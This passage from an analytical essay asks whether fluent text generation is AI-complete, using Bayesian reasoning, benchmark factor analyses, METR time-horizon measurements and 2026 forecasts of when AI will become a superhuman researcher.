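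The claim about writing seemed safe because fluent people can also plan, count and pursue goals. Nobody had met a fluent writer who lacked these abilities, so nobody knew whether fluent writing required them.

### How the conclusion depends on the meaning

"Generate text" has to mean the same thing in both premises. The conclusion changes with the meaning.

| Meaning of "generate text" | Does it require general intelligence? | Can machines do it? | What follows |
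|---|---|---|---|
| Write fluent text | No, since GPT-2 did it | Yes, since 2019 | The claim about writing is false |
| Pass as human with untrained questioners | No, since GPT-4.5 did it | Yes, since 2025 | The claim about writing is false |
| Satisfy specialists who can ask for anything in writing | Perhaps | In part | Unsettled |
| Predict text ideally | Almost certainly | No | Nothing about today's machines |

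People can avoid being proved wrong by switching between these meanings. A believer can defend the claim about writing by describing an ideal predictor, then point to a fluent news story as proof that machines have succeeded. A skeptic can ask for fluent text as proof of intelligence and, once a machine produces it, ask for something harder.

In the online discussion *Implications of GPT-2*, Gurkenglas argued that a better GPT-2 could pass a Turing test by continuing a transcript of one. Another participant doubted that GPT-2 could do even modest logic, such as sorting the list 3, 1, 2, 2. Someone replied that a small version of GPT-2 produced lists that were somewhat more sorted than not. The doubter pointed out that "2,3" may be more common online than "3,2", and proposed testing it on finding the median of five numbers instead.

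That was a fair reason to change the test, but the other participant eventually accused the doubter of moving the goalposts. They disagreed about an exception the doubter had made for "the exact same problem but with different labels". The doubter meant pairs like X + 1 = 2 and Y + 1 = 2, but the accuser thought the exception could also cover 1 + 1 and 1 + 2, in which case no success at addition would ever count.

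Alexander and Vitor avoided most of this trouble by agreeing on five prompts, a date and a judge before the pictures existed.

### A worked example

Probabilities make it easier to see how much a forecaster should change their mind. Suppose they start 60 percent confident that fluent text requires general intelligence. They then see models that write fluently but have obvious limits. They think there was a 5 percent chance of seeing this if fluent text requires general intelligence, and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't.

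The 5 percent allows for mistakes. The text may be less fluent than it looks, or the models may have abilities that nobody has found. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.03 / 0.23 ≈ 13 percent.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. Someone who started at 90 percent would still fall to 47 percent.

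The date of a success is evidence too, even before anyone has tested the model's limits. Suppose that in 2015 the same forecaster gave general AI a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2020. If fluent text requires general intelligence, it had at most a 2 percent chance of arriving by then. Suppose they gave it a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. When fluent text arrives in 2019, their 60 percent again falls to about 13 percent. If a machine does a supposedly AI-complete task surprisingly early, people have probably overestimated the task. (The two calculations use overlapping evidence, so the forecaster shouldn't apply one after the other.)

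The evidence is less clear for a stronger claim, that writing whatever specialists ask for, as well as the best-informed author could, requires general intelligence. Today's models can do some of this writing and some other intellectual work, but not all of either. This is roughly what one would expect if strong writing and general intelligence arrive together, but it could also happen if they arrive separately.

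| Claim | Starting probability | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text requires general intelligence | 60% | 5% | 50% | 13% |
| Strong writing requires it, skeptic's estimates | 60% | 30% | 40% | 53% |
| Strong writing requires it, believer's estimates | 60% | 40% | 30% | 67% |

The skeptic and the believer disagree only slightly about the chances, but the same evidence leads them to revise their views in opposite directions. Both revisions are small, so current models give a forecaster little reason to change their mind about the strong claim.

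### Whether abilities rise together

Success at one task can predict success at another even if neither requires the other. Tall people tend to have large feet, for example, though being tall doesn't require large feet. If the same models tend to be best at everything, progress in writing is a useful sign of progress elsewhere.

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations, because a much newer model is better at almost anything.

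Another method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation among models. This sum, called the first component, would explain about 20 percent of the variation if five tests measured five unrelated skills, and all of it if they measured the same skill.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explains about half the variation, and every benchmark counts positively toward it. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a much higher figure for five older tests of general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. It compares that figure with Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of 591 models and with the usual results for people.

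| Analysis | Data | Share explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 tests, 591 models | 66% |
| Krakauer | 5 tests, 19 models | 90% |
| Krakauer, with the trend over time removed | The same 5 tests and 19 models | 77% |
| Intelligence tests | People | 40–60% |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Krakauer's five tests all use written questions and answers, while Epoch AI's benchmarks also cover video, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The main factor is weaker in Epoch AI's broader set. That set is more relevant for predicting abilities unlike writing, though neither set tests robots on physical tasks such as folding laundry.

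Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening. On a set of four tests, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from four models, and with so few, one factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

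After the main factor is subtracted, seven of the ten correlations between tests are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer sees this as a further sign of specialization, but the subtraction would produce about the same average even if the remainders were random. The five tests have almost equal weight in the main factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation around −0.25. The pairs of tests that still go together are more informative. Hard mathematics stays linked to hard science, and school arithmetic to programming.

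### One ability or many separate efforts

Epoch AI also examined a second component, which captures some of what the main factor leaves out. Models score high on it if they are good at office tasks and operating a computer but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". This component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write software.

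Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

The two explanations imply different forecasts. If the deep explanation is right, better writing is good evidence that a model will also do well on tasks nobody trained it for. If the contingent explanation is right, abilities rise together only while companies keep spending on all of them, and models can improve more slowly at tasks without much training data or commercial value.

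The evidence is mixed. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. Language models later beat specialized programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict text, which is closer to what we would expect in the deep world. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, and companies' heavy spending on specialized training data stronger evidence. The wide gap between Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max on BabyVision also fits that explanation.

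One could test this by giving models an unfamiliar benchmark and checking whether their general scores predict the results. But companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is hard to know which benchmarks are unfamiliar to a model.

### What systems trained on text can do in 2026

AI has gone from failing at school word problems to settling mathematical conjectures that specialists had left open. A model that receives a written conjecture and returns a correct proof does what the examination-paper reduction requires, at least in mathematics.

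AI also does a good deal of programming and research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system.

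The more detailed figures OpenAI published in November vary by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. These figures don't contradict the September announcement, since a system can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at many shorter ones.

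METR has also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgment, and published the results in a November report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

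Reinforcement learning may explain much of this pattern. A computer can test thousands of attempted proofs or programs and reward the ones that work. Judging a research direction may take months, and experts may still disagree about whether it succeeded.

These failures matter because judging a research idea only requires reading a proposal and writing an assessment, without vision or physical manipulation. If models can't yet do this as well as experts, they haven't fully solved text generation in the strong sense. A defender of AI-completeness can then say that models have fully achieved neither strong text generation nor general intelligence. A skeptic can answer that if writing depended on a single general ability, models that already settle conjectures should be better at assessing proposals.

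### Was text close to AI-complete after all?

Today's systems began as text predictors, and they now do a large share of the intellectual work that people can do on a computer. They may have learned most of what this work requires from text, with later training only teaching them to use it. Alternatively, reinforcement learning, tools and training on images may have supplied abilities that text could not.

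The loss figures support the second interpretation, because o3 far outscored GPT-4o at the same loss and roughly half of the recent progress in open models came without better text prediction.

But reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some answers right. If a model not trained on text chose each token of a 100-token proof at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing a particular correct proof would be about 1 in 10^470. Even if billions of proofs were correct, it would almost certainly never get a reward to learn from. A model trained on text might succeed once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to start improving.

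Tool use also depends on language, since models learned largely from text how to write the programs that help them with visual puzzles. Image training is different, because text about colors doesn't teach a model to draw them.

AlphaGo relied heavily on reinforcement learning and became extremely good at one game, while GPT-3 learned only from text and could attempt almost any written task but did many of them badly. This suggests that current systems got most of their breadth from training on text, and that reinforcement learning made them much more reliable on tasks where a computer could check the answers.

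This is weak evidence for the conversion claim, that a full solution would need little further work to become general AI. GPT-3 was far from a full solution, and companies then spent six years and enormous sums on larger models and further training. Nobody has built a near-ideal predictor and checked how much it could do without further training.

### Forecasting by the length of tasks

Most current forecasts extend a measured trend instead of asking whether some task is AI-complete. The best-known trend comes from METR. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. They then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

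chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete, not how long it can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

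Ranking tasks by human time works badly across different kinds of work, as the examples of theorems and laundry showed. METR limits this problem by using mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

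Even within software, the time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

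The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

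Forecasts based on this trend have been wrong in both directions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months of that prediction, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been between 5 and 66. METR has since warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its November update added longer tasks.

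In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such projections greatly overstate what AI can do at work. At an 80 percent success rate, projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks, so some gap was to be expected. But a gap this large means a forecaster can't treat the benchmark horizon as the length of a real job that AI can take over.

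### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, once relied mainly on METR's horizons. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They began to use two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

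On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used six methods to make these forecasts.

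| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves AI | 2027 |
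| Keep only runs of the group's own model that match the current speedup | February 2027, or later with an added condition |

Several of these methods depend on the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR had judged that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3, for which the same arithmetic gives 1.2.

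Outsiders can't check the estimate closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Only three months earlier, the probability of a speedup this large by November was below 4 percent even in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model.

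Research taste is especially uncertain. In a typical run of the group's model that matches METR's estimate, AI has the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which is hard to reconcile with that result, although METR tested public models and Anthropic has stronger ones of its own.

### Whether these forecasts rank tasks by difficulty

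Among these methods, METR's time horizons rely most directly on a ranking, because they order tasks by how long they take people. Loss trends need no ranking, but a forecaster can't tell from them which abilities will come next. The Epoch Capabilities Index ranks benchmarks by difficulty, which it estimates from models' scores, so nobody has to guess beforehand whether writing is harder than drawing. However, it can't estimate the difficulty of a task that no model has attempted.

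The AI Futures Project's forecast also depends on one task, AI research, more than it may appear to. If AI can do AI research better than people, it can work on whatever else machines still can't do. AI research would then be AI-complete in Mueller's sense, since solving it would solve all the rest. It is a better candidate than writing because AI research consists of giving machines new abilities.

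But the conversion may be slow. A superhuman researcher would still need computers to run experiments and data from the physical world for robots. If collecting that data takes years, AI could surpass people at research well before it can wire a house.
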